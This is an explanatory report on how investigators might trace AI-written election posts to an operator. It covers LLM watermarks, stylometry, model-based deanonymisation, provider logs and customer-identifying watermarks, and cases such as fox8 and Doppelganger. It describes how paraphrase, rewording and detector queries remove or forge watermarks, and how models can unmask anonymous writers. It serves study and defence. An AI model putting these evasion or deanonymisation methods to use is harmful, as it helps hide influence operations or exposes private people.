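| What happened to the text | SAMark, book summaries | SynthID-Text, book summaries | SAMark, web text | SynthID-Text, web text |
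|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 99.8% | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| Rewritten | 90.5% | 23.8% | 78.6% | 44.1% |
| Rewritten more heavily | 88.1% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 25.1% |
| Translated and translated back | 87.1% | 12.6% | 84.2% | 44.1% |

These gains are large, but the model generates about 47 tokens for every token it publishes because most drafts are discarded. That is probably too much computation for a commercial chatbot.

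*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) needs far less computation because it still marks one token at a time. Writing 300 tokens took 13.35 seconds with the mark and 12.93 without. The method sorts the model's vocabulary into four clusters of tokens with similar meanings. Its keyed formula takes the clusters of the preceding tokens as input, whereas an ordinary scheme uses the tokens themselves. In most cases the formula then picks a cluster, and the model draws its next token from that cluster in the usual proportions. Averaged over the formula's random outputs, each token is as likely as it would be without the mark. If someone replaces a word with a synonym from the same cluster, that word and the words after it still count as matches.

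PASA's watermark survived paraphrase less well than SAMark's, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. When DIPPER, a paraphrasing model from 2023, reworded PASA texts, the detector caught 54% to 59% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on how much DIPPER changed the word order. The detection rate for the green-list scheme was 31% to 48%. With heavy word replacement, detection fell from 72% to 15% when the formula used eight preceding clusters instead of three.

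Neither scheme's developers tested it on social media posts. Ai and He list very short texts among PASA's limitations, because its detector, like the others, adds up evidence token by token. By a rough calculation, a post also gives SAMark's detector little evidence. The sentences in Huo and colleagues' experiments average just over 20 tokens, so an election post has about three. The detector has to infer from the text which region the software picked. In an unmarked post, all three sentences will lie on the same side of one line a quarter of the time by chance, and on the same side of both lines about 6% of the time. So even if the mark is perfectly preserved in three sentences, about 6% of human posts will show the same pattern. Getting below 1% takes five sentences, or about 100 tokens. The detector also uses each sentence's distance from the lines, which may help a little. But a person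 who writes only about one election will produce sentences with similar meanings, and those will tend to fall on the same side without any mark.

Pooling the account's posts doesn't easily fix this either. SAMark picks a new region for each answer, so 20 posts from separate requests would point in different directions if joined into one text. The investigator would have to score each post separately and then combine the results.

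No provider has announced that it uses either scheme. The marks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have deployed all depend on the exact words.

### Human text that tests positive

A detector sometimes finds a watermark in text that the provider's model didn't write. Some of these false positives happen by chance, and the real false-positive rate can be well above the nominal one. Luan and colleagues tested several detectors on a million unmarked texts at a nominal rate of 1 in 100,000, which should give about ten false positives. Their own detector gave six and one version of the green-list scheme gave ten, but another version gave 136. A provider that quotes a false-positive rate should say whether it measured or calculated it.

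A harder case is text that a person wrote and a model then edited. *Watermarks Without Verification* notes that detectors set their thresholds on the assumption that the text contains no mark, and that little has been published on error rates for mixed text. A post that a voter wrote and had Claude smooth out could therefore test positive, at an unknown rate.

Someone might also make a text test positive on purpose. Luan and colleagues showed that a person without the key can use a detector's answers to construct such a text, if the detector reveals enough detail and permits enough queries. Their constructed texts passed 100% of the time for two schemes and 90% for a third. A positive result is therefore weaker evidence if the operator could have had access to the detector. OpenAI's tool is harder to exploit this way because access is restricted and it reports only whether it finds a mark.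 Wider access, which many researchers and journalists want, would make it easier.

Tamim and Khan cite distillation research in which a student model picked up traces of its teacher's watermark, so a positive watermark test might come from an open model trained on a watermarked model's output.

Watermarks that survive heavy editing also survive the malicious edits that Puccetti warns about, while watermarks that nobody can forge are easy to remove. For example, one scheme in Luan and colleagues' comparison hides a cryptographic signature in the text, which anyone can verify but only the key holder can produce. The signature needs about 1,000 tokens of text, and both synonym replacement and paraphrase destroyed it. With watermarks tied to meaning, the better they tolerate rewording, the more an attacker can probably change without removing them.

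### One edited election post

Suppose the operator, working in the EU after OpenAI's rollout, had ChatGPT write one of the 20 posts and then changed 11 of its 45 words. Unedited, the post had about a 28% chance of testing positive at a 1% false-positive rate. Scaling down from the 17% figure gives the edited version a chance of about 4% to 6%, so a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 4 to 6. If 2% of the posts under examination came from OpenAI's marked models, a flagged post would have a 7% to 11% chance of being one of them, compared with 36% for an unedited post. A negative result would provide almost no evidence, because 94% to 96% of such edited posts test negative, as do 99% of unmarked ones.

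Somebody could copy the post and replace only the candidate's name, and this much smaller edit could matter more for the investigation. The watermark would be nearly intact, and a test would have about a 23% chance of a positive result. That result would link OpenAI to an attack on a candidate ChatGPT had never mentioned.

Pooling posts restores some of the detection power lost to editing. If the operator changed a quarter of the words in all 20 posts, the same scaling gives a 52% to 85% chance that the combined 1,200 tokens test positive. The range is wide because the estimate depends on whether OpenAI's 17% came from passages of 200 or 400 tokens. The estimate also assumes that edited posts behave like shorter versions of OpenAI's test passages, which nobody has checked.

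If the operator had a second model reword every post, OpenAI's watermark would probably be undetectable even in the pooled text. But the second model may add its own watermark, so a post that ChatGPT drafted and Claude reworded could test negative for OpenAI and positive for Anthropic. The investigator should therefore send the posts to every provider whose detector is available, including those whose models ranked low in the style comparison.

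## Linking posts to an operator by writing style

Even a positive watermark test identifies only a provider. To link the 20 election posts to a person, the investigator can compare them with the writing of known people. This works fairly well if a person typed the posts, the list of suspects is short, and there are hundreds of messages from each suspect. If a chatbot wrote or reworded the posts, most of the style needed for the comparison is gone, although the posts may still contain facts about the operator.

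### What counts as a person's style

Authorship attribution picks the most likely author of a text from a set of candidates, such as the 20 people on a campaign's staff. Authorship verification decides whether two texts or sets of texts, such as the posts from the election account and from one staff member's personal account, have the same author. Verification usually suits an investigation better because it can return "no" for every suspect.

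Both need features that differ between writers but stay fairly constant for each writer. The oldest are function words such as "of", "but" and "which", which people use constantly and mostly without thinking. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023, updated 2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts. Comparing the frequencies of 60 function words identified the correct student out of two 81.5% of the time. Using 50 function words and eight punctuation marks raised this to 88.1%.

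A 45-word post contains perhaps 20 function words but about 250 overlapping three-character sequences, so methods for short texts rely more on character sequences, usually two to five characters long. These sequences reflect spelling ("organise" or "organize"), word endings, punctuation, emoticons and abbreviations such as "cuz".

Newer methods learn the features. LUAR, a widely used one, is a neural network trained to turn texts into lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts share an author. To attribute a post, the software finds the candidate whose known writing has the numbers closest to the post's.

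All of this assumes that a writer's habits are stable and distinctive, and linguists disagree about how far this is true. Some hold that every speaker has a personal version of the language. Wang reports that others think the methods mostly detect how a person writes in one kind of situation. If so, an operator's work emails may be a poor guide to the same person's angry political posts. Habits also change over time. In a German benchmark of forum posts, reviews and fan fiction, verification scores fell from 0.90 for texts written within a year of each other to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart.

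Subject matter causes even more trouble, because software that seems to identify a writer's style may be detecting the topic instead. In a Reddit experiment that Wang cites, a verifier had an AUC of 0.79 when the different-author pairs could come from anywhere on the site, but only 0.58, not far above guessing, when both texts in those pairs came from the same conversation. Posts about the election are similarly close in topic.

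### Accuracy on tweets and text messages

Early research showed that short messages could be attributed to their authors, but only with a lot of reference writing. Layton, Watters and Dazeley reported in 2010 that they could attribute tweets of up to 140 characters far better than chance, and that accuracy stopped improving much beyond about 120 known tweets per author. In 2013, Schwartz and colleagues combined character sequences, word sequences and distinctive patterns. Wang reports a 2017 comparison in which a neural network scored a few points higher than their method. *Forensic Authorship Analysis of Microblogging Texts Using N-Grams and Stylometric Features* (2020) describes a similar experiment with text messages.

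| Messages | Candidates | Known messages per candidate | Messages tested together | Right author chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 50 | 50 | 1 | 51% |
| Tweets | 50 | 1,000 | 1 | 71% |
| Tweets | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 30% |
| Text messages | 20 | over 500 | 1 | 41% |
| Text messages | 20 | over 500 | 20 | 88% |
| Text messages | 20 | 100 | 20 | 61% |
| Text messages | 20 | 50 | 20 | under 48% |

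Pooling 20 messages more than doubled accuracy on the text messages, which is encouraging for tracing an account with 20 posts. But most of the gain disappeared when each candidate had only 50 known messages, and many suspects will have fewer than 50 public ones. The text-message researchers also picked the longest messages, so accuracy on ordinary ones is probably lower.

Some studies report higher accuracy, but on easier problems. A model in *The Trumpiest Trump?* (2019) correctly classified 90% of tweets, which averaged 19 words. It only had to choose between "this user" and "not this user", so guessing would have been right half the time. It also had an average of 6,738 tweets from each of 15 users. *Writer Identification Using Microblogging Texts for Social Media Forensics* (2020) cites a study that identified the right author among 10,000 Twitter users 53.2% of the time. Each user's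 tweets in that study came from a single month, and people tend to stay on the same few subjects for that long, so topic probably explains much of that accuracy.

Text length also affects verification. Wang reports that cutting texts to 250 characters, about the length of an election post, lowered one verifier's score from 0.97 to 0.73 and another's from 0.92 to 0.51.

### Verification on X posts in 2026

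General-purpose language models can now do authorship verification without special training. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested several on posts from X, formerly Twitter. Each model read 20 older posts by a target user, then judged whether that user had written each of 40 newer posts, 20 by the user and 20 by other people from the same period. The tests covered 15 settings, combining three ways of choosing a sample of 50 target users (at random, recently active, most active) with five ways of choosing the other people's posts.

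GPT-4, a 2023 model, did best, with an average F1 of 84.5 out of 100, which on this balanced test means it was right about 84% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 75.5 and DeepSeek-V3 75.1. The scores in the table are averages over the three ways of picking users.

| Whose posts the target's posts were mixed with | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Random other users | 94 | 85 |
| People who follow the target and whom the target follows | 84 | 79 |
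| People whom the target follows | 82 | 72 |
| The target's followers | 82 | 76 |
| Anyone posting on similar topics | 80 | 66 |

Changing the comparison posts shifted the five language models' scores by 17 points on average, while changing the target users shifted them by only 6. GPT-4 also scored 85 on posts published after its training data ended, so memorised tweets don't explain the result.

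Posts on similar topics are the closest match for the election account, because the realistic alternative to a suspect is someone else who posts about the same election. If GPT-4 makes false matches and false non-matches at equal rates, its "same author" verdict on one post has a likelihood ratio of about 4 when the alternative is such a person and about 16 when it is a random user. An investigator who tested the method on random users would therefore overstate the evidence fourfold.

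### Why a result among 50 authors does not transfer to a platform

Suppose pooling 20 posts produces a much better test, which accepts the true operator 90% of the time and any other person 1% of the time. The table shows what happens as the investigator tests more people, with the operator always among them.

| People compared | Wrong matches expected | Chance that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|
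| 50 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | under 0.01% |

If the operator isn't among the people compared, every match is wrong. Choosing only the best match instead of accepting everyone above a threshold helps, but accuracy still falls as the number of candidates grows. In an example Wang gives, a character-based method chose the right author about 80% of the time with two candidates and 11% with 145. In the best large-scale result from the older literature, a method given three posts ranked the right blogger first among 100,000 in a fifth of cases, which is 20,000 times better than guessing.

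Recent models have partly overcome this limit, at least for people who write a lot online. In an early anecdote, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from unpublished drafts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) then tested this systematically by giving a model one text and asking who wrote it, with no web access, candidate list or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right username for 31% of about 1,250 Reddit comments, all published after its training data ended.

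| Commenter's posts in that forum over the past year | Fable 5.2 names the username |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1–50 | 13% |
| Over 500 | 69% |

On recent public texts, including these comments, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence, which it did for a quarter of its answers. So a very large pool of possible authors no longer protects a prolific writer, though it still protects most people. Of 281 comments by users the model rated as completely unfamiliar, it correctly attributed 0.4% in all five runs.

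These results depend on content as well as style. Fable 5.2 named 79% of commenters in a forum on the programming language C++ and 13% in one on anthropology. When it answered correctly on peer reviews of scientific papers, it tended to cite technical reasoning and references to earlier work. It also did better on longer stories, naming the writers of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

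An operator's throwaway account is harder to trace, because the model has to recognise a writer it knows under another name. The closest test used 15,136 reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, which never made the reviewers' names public. Fable 5.2 identified 55% of the reviewers. But those reviewers publish research under their own names, and a review contains much more evidence of who wrote it than an election post does.

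### What remains when a model writes the words

In the cases discussed so far, the person under investigation chose the words. Posts written by a chatbot can contain traces of the model, the operator's prompt, and any edits the operator made afterwards.

The model's style is usually the strongest trace. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) asked models to write as particular people and compared the results using LUAR. Texts that the same Qwen model wrote as different people had a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.75 between texts by Qwen and another model, GLM-4. Generated texts had a similarity of 0.45 to 0.49 to real people's writing. A verifier could therefore attribute two unrelated accounts to the same author when they only used the same model. To avoid this, the investigator needs comparison accounts that used that model but belong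 to other people.

Some operators write a post themselves and have a chatbot improve it. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) simulated this by taking texts from before chatbots existed and having a small Qwen model rewrite them for clarity and professionalism. They then tested whether LUAR, which had learned each author's style from original texts, could identify the author of each rewritten text.

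| Authors | Guessing | Original text | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bloggers | 2% | 81.5% | 15% |
| 20 email writers | 5% | 71% | 19% |
| 25 journalists | 4% | 71% | 70% |

Rewriting by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash removed nearly as much of the bloggers' style. The journalists remained recognisable because each covered a fixed subject, which rewriting doesn't change. Correcting only grammar and spelling removed far less style, but asking the model to preserve the author's voice did not prevent most of the loss.

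In a group of 20 bloggers, eight original messages were enough to identify every author. With rewritten messages, accuracy levelled off at about 50%, however many the researchers pooled. That is ten times better than guessing, so some trace of the author's style survives rewriting. These texts averaged 190 words, and posts a quarter as long would probably retain less of it.

After AI rewrites a text, the remaining clues to its author are mostly in the content. *ECHO* (2026), a study of anonymous peer review, measured how much different clues revealed about which submitted paper belonged to a review's author. Heavy AI rewriting reduced the information in style from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, but reduced the information in content only from 1.12 to 1.09 bits.

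An operator whose prompt gives only a topic and a stance contributes much less of their own style to the post. The closest experiment is in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), where 81 people wrote short notes for personal texts such as wedding vows. OpenAI's o4-mini turned the notes into drafts of about 150 words. The researchers found no evidence that the style of a person's notes carried over into the draft.

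An operator's writing style can carry over into a model's output when the operator pastes whole sentences into the prompt. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation*, a model's output matched the intended author 22% of the time when the prompt contained only a summary of the content. Including the first sentence of the author's real post raised this to 50%. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) provides very limited evidence of the same effect. Fifteen people compared a model's reply in a Twitter conversation with the speaker's real reply. A third of them found the model's reply more authentic when the model had seen the original conversation, but none did when it had seen a version without the speaker's informal and demographic cues.

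The prompts are much more revealing. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) studied 20,680 prompts from 1,034 people and found that a person's habitual word choice identifies them well. But an investigator may have only the posts, while providers may hold the prompts in their records.

A persona can also point to the wrong person. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models struggled to imitate ordinary people even when given writing samples, especially in informal writing. Current models do better with people they already know. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and forum, and had it write two comments in that user's style. When asked to name the author of each comment, Opus 5.5 named the imitated user at least once for 74 of the 166 accounts it knew best. People may also accept imitations of their own writing. Davoudi and colleagues showed 12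 people tweets that models had written in their style, and the participants rated 65% to 73% of each model's tweets as something they would "probably" or "definitely" write. So a match between the election account and a local activist might mean only that the operator told a chatbot to sound like that activist.

*The operator's edits.* In Baumler and colleagues' experiment, the participants then edited the drafts to sound like themselves. The edits moved the text towards each person's own style, but the edited drafts were still closer to the model's writing, and to other people's edited drafts, than to the person's unaided writing. The participants thought the edited texts represented their style.

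Evidence on whether operators can be recognised through a model's writing is therefore limited. None of these experiments had a model write short posts from only a topic and a stance, then tested whether any method could identify who wrote the prompt. Desai and colleagues come closest with real texts. Of 1,559 recent public peer reviews, the detector Pangram labelled 770 as AI-generated, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. Some of these reviewers may have been hard to recognise anyway, but posts generated from only a topic and a stance would give the models even fewer clues.

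### Matching accounts by what they reveal

The details people mention, such as a job, a neighbourhood or a favourite film, can also identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such details. A language model first summarises everything an account reveals about its owner. Software then finds the candidates with the most similar summaries, and a stronger model compares the best candidates in detail and rates its confidence in a match. If that confidence is below a chosen threshold, the system gives no answer.

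In their main test, the researchers tried to link 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the right answers because these users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and names before the test. The system found 45.1% of the matches at a threshold where 99% of its answers were right. An older method that compared lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

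Larger candidate pools hurt the system less than they hurt style comparison. When 90% of its answers were right, it found 68% of matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The amount people revealed mattered far more. In a test that split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles, the system linked 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who mentioned at least ten.

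Subject matter is a different kind of evidence from style. Experts in writing style try to remove its influence, whereas Lermen and colleagues use it as the main signal. An investigator can check each factual claim in a content match, but can't look anything up to confirm a style match, which is a statistical resemblance. If an account mentions night shifts at a certain hospital and a child at a certain school, staff lists and school records could show how many people fit. The *ECHO* results suggest that rewording leaves such claims largely intact. However, a claim can be false, or true of many people, and a chatbot playing "a nurse and mother of three" will invent details freely.

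The accuracy figures are probably also too high for an operator who is hiding. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their LinkedIn page aren't trying to stay anonymous, and they expect the share of matches found to be lower elsewhere.

They argue that wrong matches should stay rare, and estimate that simpler versions of the system would still find 9% of matches, with 90% of answers right, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That accuracy would require no more than about one wrong match per million accounts without a true match, but the test included only 5,000 such accounts. Even with no errors among them, the true error rate could be as high as one in 1,700. At that rate, a search of a million accounts would produce 9 right answers and about 600 wrong ones. An investigator who searches a whole platform for the election account's operator should expect results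 closer to these than to the 99% figure.

### The election account's operator

Suppose that the investigator suspects one of 20 campaign workers. What each method could show depends on how the operator made the posts.

| How the operator made the 20 posts | Comparing style | Matching content |
|---|---|---|
| Typed them | Could pick out the operator if each suspect has hundreds of known posts | Works if the posts reveal several personal details |
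| Typed drafts and had a chatbot reword them | Weak, probably right less than half the time | Almost as good as for typed posts |
| Gave a chatbot a topic and a stance | Mostly detects the model | Little to find, and any personal details are probably invented |
| Told a chatbot to imitate a real person | May point to that person | May also point to that person |

For typed posts, the text-message results suggest an accuracy of up to 88% among 20 suspects, but the real figure is probably lower because all 20 campaign workers write about the same candidate. The investigator should use each worker's recent political posts as reference writing and add the accounts of uninvolved supporters of the same candidate to the comparison. If several of these supporters match the election account as well as the chief suspect does, the style match is not evidence that the suspect runs it.

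If a chatbot wrote the posts from a topic and a stance, the investigator should read all 20 for details the model couldn't have made up. For example, one post might complain about a change to a polling place before the local news reported it. That would narrow the search to people who knew about the change early, whatever the writing style.

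## Linking posts to an operator through provider records and account behaviour

Generating and publishing 20 posts also creates records outside the text. If a commercial chatbot wrote the election posts, its provider sent them to a particular customer, and the platform received them from a particular device. These records can identify an operator far more reliably than writing style can, but companies hold them and keep some for only a few weeks.

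### Searching a provider's stored outputs

A provider that keeps a copy of everything its models write can search those copies for a post. Krishna and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. Software compares the post with every stored text and reports a match if the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold. BM25, a standard search-engine formula that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight, worked better than a search that converts texts into lists of numbers representing their meaning.

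The main advantage of a search is that it can still find text after rewording, which removes most watermarks. The researchers had three models of the time write 300-token answers, then reworded them heavily with the paraphrasing model DIPPER. At a 1% false-positive rate, BM25 still found 96% to 98% of the answers, while a green-list watermark detector found 56% at most. But the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five rounds of rewording can cut the accuracy of such a search by 75%.

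Krishna and colleagues also shortened the reworded texts and searched for them among 2 million stored ones. The search found fewer than a quarter of the 20-word texts, but the rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 words, roughly the length of an election post. That is a much better result for short text than any watermark test has produced.

However, a popular chatbot's database would hold far more than 2 million texts. As the database grows, a human post is more likely to resemble a stored text, so the provider has to raise the similarity threshold and then misses more reworded posts. When Krishna and colleagues expanded a collection of Wikipedia-style texts from 1 million to 15 million, the share of reworded texts they found fell from 90% to 80%. For texts modelled on old books, it fell by only one percentage point.

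If a human-written post has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any given stored text, the chance of a false match is 1.5% against 15 million texts and 63% against a billion. False matches are much more likely for stock phrases, since "Make a plan to vote on Tuesday" has probably come up in thousands of conversations.

An exact copy of the post in the provider's records is much stronger evidence. If each of a post's 60 tokens had one bit of entropy, the chance of the model writing the same post again from the same prompt would be about 1 in 10¹⁸. The remaining innocent explanation is that a customer pasted in a post that was already public, perhaps to have it translated or checked, and the chatbot repeated it. The provider can rule that out if the stored text is older than the post.

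Searching for all 20 posts helps even when the operator reworded them, because the matches should lead to the same customer. If a provider has 100 million customers and each post matches ten of them at random, the probability that any customer matches two or more of the posts by chance is about 1 in 5,000. The real probability is higher because a marketing agency that generates thousands of election posts for legitimate clients will match far more often than a student who uses the chatbot for chemistry. The provider should therefore compare the suspect with other customers who write about the election.

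### What retention and privacy rules leave to search

Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage to keeping a searchable database of a model's outputs, because the database would hold a copy of users' private conversations. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's entire output would take up about 5 terabytes a month, and that one search would take 130 seconds on a laptop.

Even a search tool that returns only yes or no reveals something about chatbot users. An employer could submit an anonymous complaint to find out whether its author had used a chatbot, or try several versions of a suspected draft. Sharing the results more widely would expose users more. A Federation of American Scientists proposal, *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions*, suggests guidance on letting search engines index the records of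 free AI models, so that anyone could look for a match. This would help investigators who have no contacts at a provider, but it would also put the conversations of people using free chatbots into a public index.

Puccetti argues that storing all outputs would make it impossible for users to exercise their right to erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That seems too strong, because a provider could delete a customer's entries on request, and the right has exceptions. But an operator could also request deletion, which would remove the evidence.

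The EU's Code of Practice makes logging optional, although Freshfields notes that the first draft required it "where necessary". Under the European Commission's final text, a provider may log outputs to supplement its watermark but can't rely on logging alone. A provider that does so must log only output data, let users control what the log contains and how long it lasts, and delete entries once they have served their purpose. These rules don't require providers to keep prompts. Such a log could show that a provider's model wrote a post, but it might contain nothing about who requested it, and a careful operator could probably turn it off.

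Providers keep conversation records for their own purposes, and these are linked to accounts. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic keeps consumer conversations for 30 days, or for five years if the user agrees to their use in training, which an operator is unlikely to do. If the 20 posts appeared at regular intervals over the 30 days before the election, Anthropic would still have records for about 13 of them if it received a request ten days after the election. If the request came 30 days after the election, it would have none, unless it had kept some for safety or legal reasons.

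Providers can also look for operators without waiting for someone to send them a post. According to Anthropic's *Identifiers of AI-generated material*, the company runs classifiers on users' prompts to find violations of its rules. These rules forbid coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning networks of accounts that deceive people about who runs them. The prompt is often more revealing than the output, because an instruction to write 20 posts in different voices is unusual even if each post, such as one by "a nurse and mother of three", may look ordinary.

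### Watermarks that would encode a customer's identity

A provider could avoid storing conversations by putting the customer's identity into the watermark. The simplest way is to give each customer a separate key. To trace a post, the provider tests it against every key and picks the customer whose key fits best.

Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, point out that a provider could use watermarks that identify users to find and close spam accounts without monitoring every customer's requests. They also see a privacy risk, since a whistleblower who has a chatbot reword a statement to disguise their style would add an identifier to it.

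False matches become a problem when a provider has many keys to test. If it tests a post against a million keys and each test has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 1,000 customers will match by chance. To keep the risk of any false match at 1%, each test needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100 million. The table shows roughly how many tokens a provider needs at that rate to catch 80% of texts marked with the green-list watermark from the earlier examples, which raises the green share from 25% to 35%.

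| Customers to tell apart | False-positive rate allowed per key | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 800 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1,100 |

The evidence needed to identify a customer grows slowly with the number of customers, so text length is the main constraint. A watermarked 60-token post would typically have 21 green tokens under its own customer's key. About 5% of other keys would produce at least as many by chance, so with a million customers, about 50,000 others would match at least as well as the right one.

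A better detector can't overcome this limit. Testing one key requires at least 4.6 bits and testing a million keys requires at least 20.5, but an election post marked with a 10% entropy budget has at most 6. Six bits could narrow a million customers down to about 16,000, which might still help shorten a search of stored outputs. Puccetti mentions research that combines identity marks with logging in this way.

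The whole account's 1,200 tokens would identify the right customer among a million about 98% of the time if the operator used one customer account and published the posts unedited. If the operator changed a quarter of the words, 42% of the evidence would remain, and the account would hardly ever pass the test.

Other designs write an identification number into the text as a string of bits. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) describes one intended for short texts. A secret codebook assigns each of about 17 million possible customers a different string of 127 bits. For each token, a keyed formula splits the vocabulary in half, and the software boosts one half to write a 0 or the other to write a 1. To trace a text, the software reads off the bits and finds the closest string in the codebook. Any two strings differ in at least 35 places, so the software finds the right customer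 even if up to 17 of the 127 bits are wrong.

The method recovered the number almost perfectly from 200-token texts. It also did well at 127 tokens with base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as chatbots. Results were weaker for very short texts from some instruction-tuned models, the kind that includes chatbots, because their word choices are more predictable. With only 60 bits, the same kind of code would be guaranteed to correct only about three errors. Janas and colleagues make the mark very strong by multiplying the odds of the favoured words by about 400, but it still doesn't reliably survive inserted words or heavier rewriting.

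High recovery rates can also mislead, because researchers usually measure them on texts that do contain an identity. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), a paper on one such watermark, points out that these figures do not show whether a decoded message actually exists. *XMark* (2026) makes the same point about its competitors, whose decoders may produce a customer number from a text that has no watermark. Its own decoder first checks whether the pattern is uneven enough to be real. Without such a check, a provider would link every submitted post to a customer, including posts written by hand.

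Fu and Russell measured how this problem grows with the number of customers. They watermarked answers from a small open model, mixed them with unmarked text in various proportions, and tested a method that accepts a text as watermarked if any customer's key scores above a threshold. The method wrongly accepted 17.8% of unmarked texts with 20 possible customers and 29.5% with 2,000. They had not set the thresholds to hold false positives at a low rate such as 1%, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

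Their remedy uses about half of the tokens for a common mark, which shows only that the provider's model wrote the text, and the rest to identify the customer. The false-positive rate then stayed between 9.5% and 17.3%, with no upward trend. But this leaves fewer tokens for identifying the customer. With 2,000 customers, the new method was fully correct, including naming the right customer where there was one, for 69% of texts, compared with 72% for the old method.

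Going by the companies' public statements, none of this is in use. Anthropic says that its watermark and key hold no information about the user. OpenAI's statement is narrower and covers only its detector, which Rijo reports does not identify the user. The company might still be able to connect a text to a customer through its own records.

### Account and network evidence

A social media platform can find out who published a post without knowing who or what wrote it. It has the email address or phone number behind an account, the devices that logged in, and the network address of each login. For advertisements, it also has payment details.

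Unrelated people can share a network address, since a mobile carrier or a university can put thousands of users behind one. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the user's address behind its own, but an operator has to remember to use it every time. If an account logs in 200 times through a VPN and once from a campaign's office, the office login is more useful evidence than all the others. It still identifies only a connection, which a visitor or a neighbour might have used.

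Investigators outside the platform have to rely on public information, mainly when accounts post, what they link to and which other accounts they follow or repeat. These patterns are better evidence that accounts belong together than of who runs them. Searching a whole platform for them also turns up coincidences. If each post from one account has a 1% chance of appearing within a minute of some post from an unrelated account, the chance of five or more such coincidences between two accounts with 20 posts each is about 1.4 in a million. But 10,000 accounts posting about an election form 50 million pairs, and about 70 of those pairs would show the pattern by chance. Real accounts also react to the same news at the same time, which would add many more.

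Links can be stronger evidence. Thousands of unconnected people will share a story from a national newspaper, but 50 accounts that keep linking to the same obscure website are probably connected to it. Details such as the website's registration, hosting company and advertising accounts then provide new leads.

Platform and provider records are most useful when combined. A platform could give a provider the times of the 20 posts, and the provider could look for customers who received an answer in the five minutes before each one. If an ordinary customer is active in 1% of such windows, the chance that any of 100 million customers would match ten of the 20 by luck is less than one in a million. The comparison uses no text, so paraphrase doesn't affect it. The method fails if the operator generated all the posts in one sitting and scheduled them, and it would wrongly flag any business whose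 software queries the model around the clock. The two companies would also need a legal basis for sharing the data, which may mean a court order.

### Four operations and what exposed them

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), by Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University, describes fox8, the best-known botnet to be exposed by its own text. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Many of the accounts that had posted it belonged to people quoting ChatGPT, so the phrase alone was weak evidence that an account was a bot. But a group of them also kept linking to the same few websites, including fox8.news, and the researchers eventually identified 1,140 accounts that appeared to belong to one network. Detectors could not reliably distinguish the network's other posts from those of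 human users. The study did not name the person or company behind the accounts.

An operator's prompts can provide more evidence. In a June 2025 threat report, OpenAI described an operation it called "Sneer Review", which probably originated in China and used ChatGPT to write short posts and comments for several platforms. Its operators had also asked ChatGPT to draft a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. OpenAI found that the accounts' behaviour on social media closely matched this description. Outside investigators could not have obtained that document by analysing the posts.

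Investigators identified the operators of the Russian campaign known as Doppelganger before the campaign was known to use chatbots. The campaign copied the websites of real newspapers, and researchers traced it partly through the copies. Meta, the owner of Facebook, publicly linked it to two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency, in December 2022. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that people connected with the campaign were using its models to write comments in several European languages. That September, the US Justice Department seized 32 internet domains and published an affidavit that quoted internal planning documents.

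The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit came to light because its operators disclosed it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some of the accounts posed as people with invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor. The researchers then told the forum's moderators, who made the experiment public in April 2025. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user had raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated, even though the forum's users look for weak points in each other's arguments.

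| Operation | What exposed it | What identified the operator |
|---|---|---|
| fox8 | Refusal messages and shared links | Nothing published |
| Sneer Review | OpenAI's records | The operators' own prompts, in part |
| Doppelganger | Copied news websites | Platform investigation, later internal documents |
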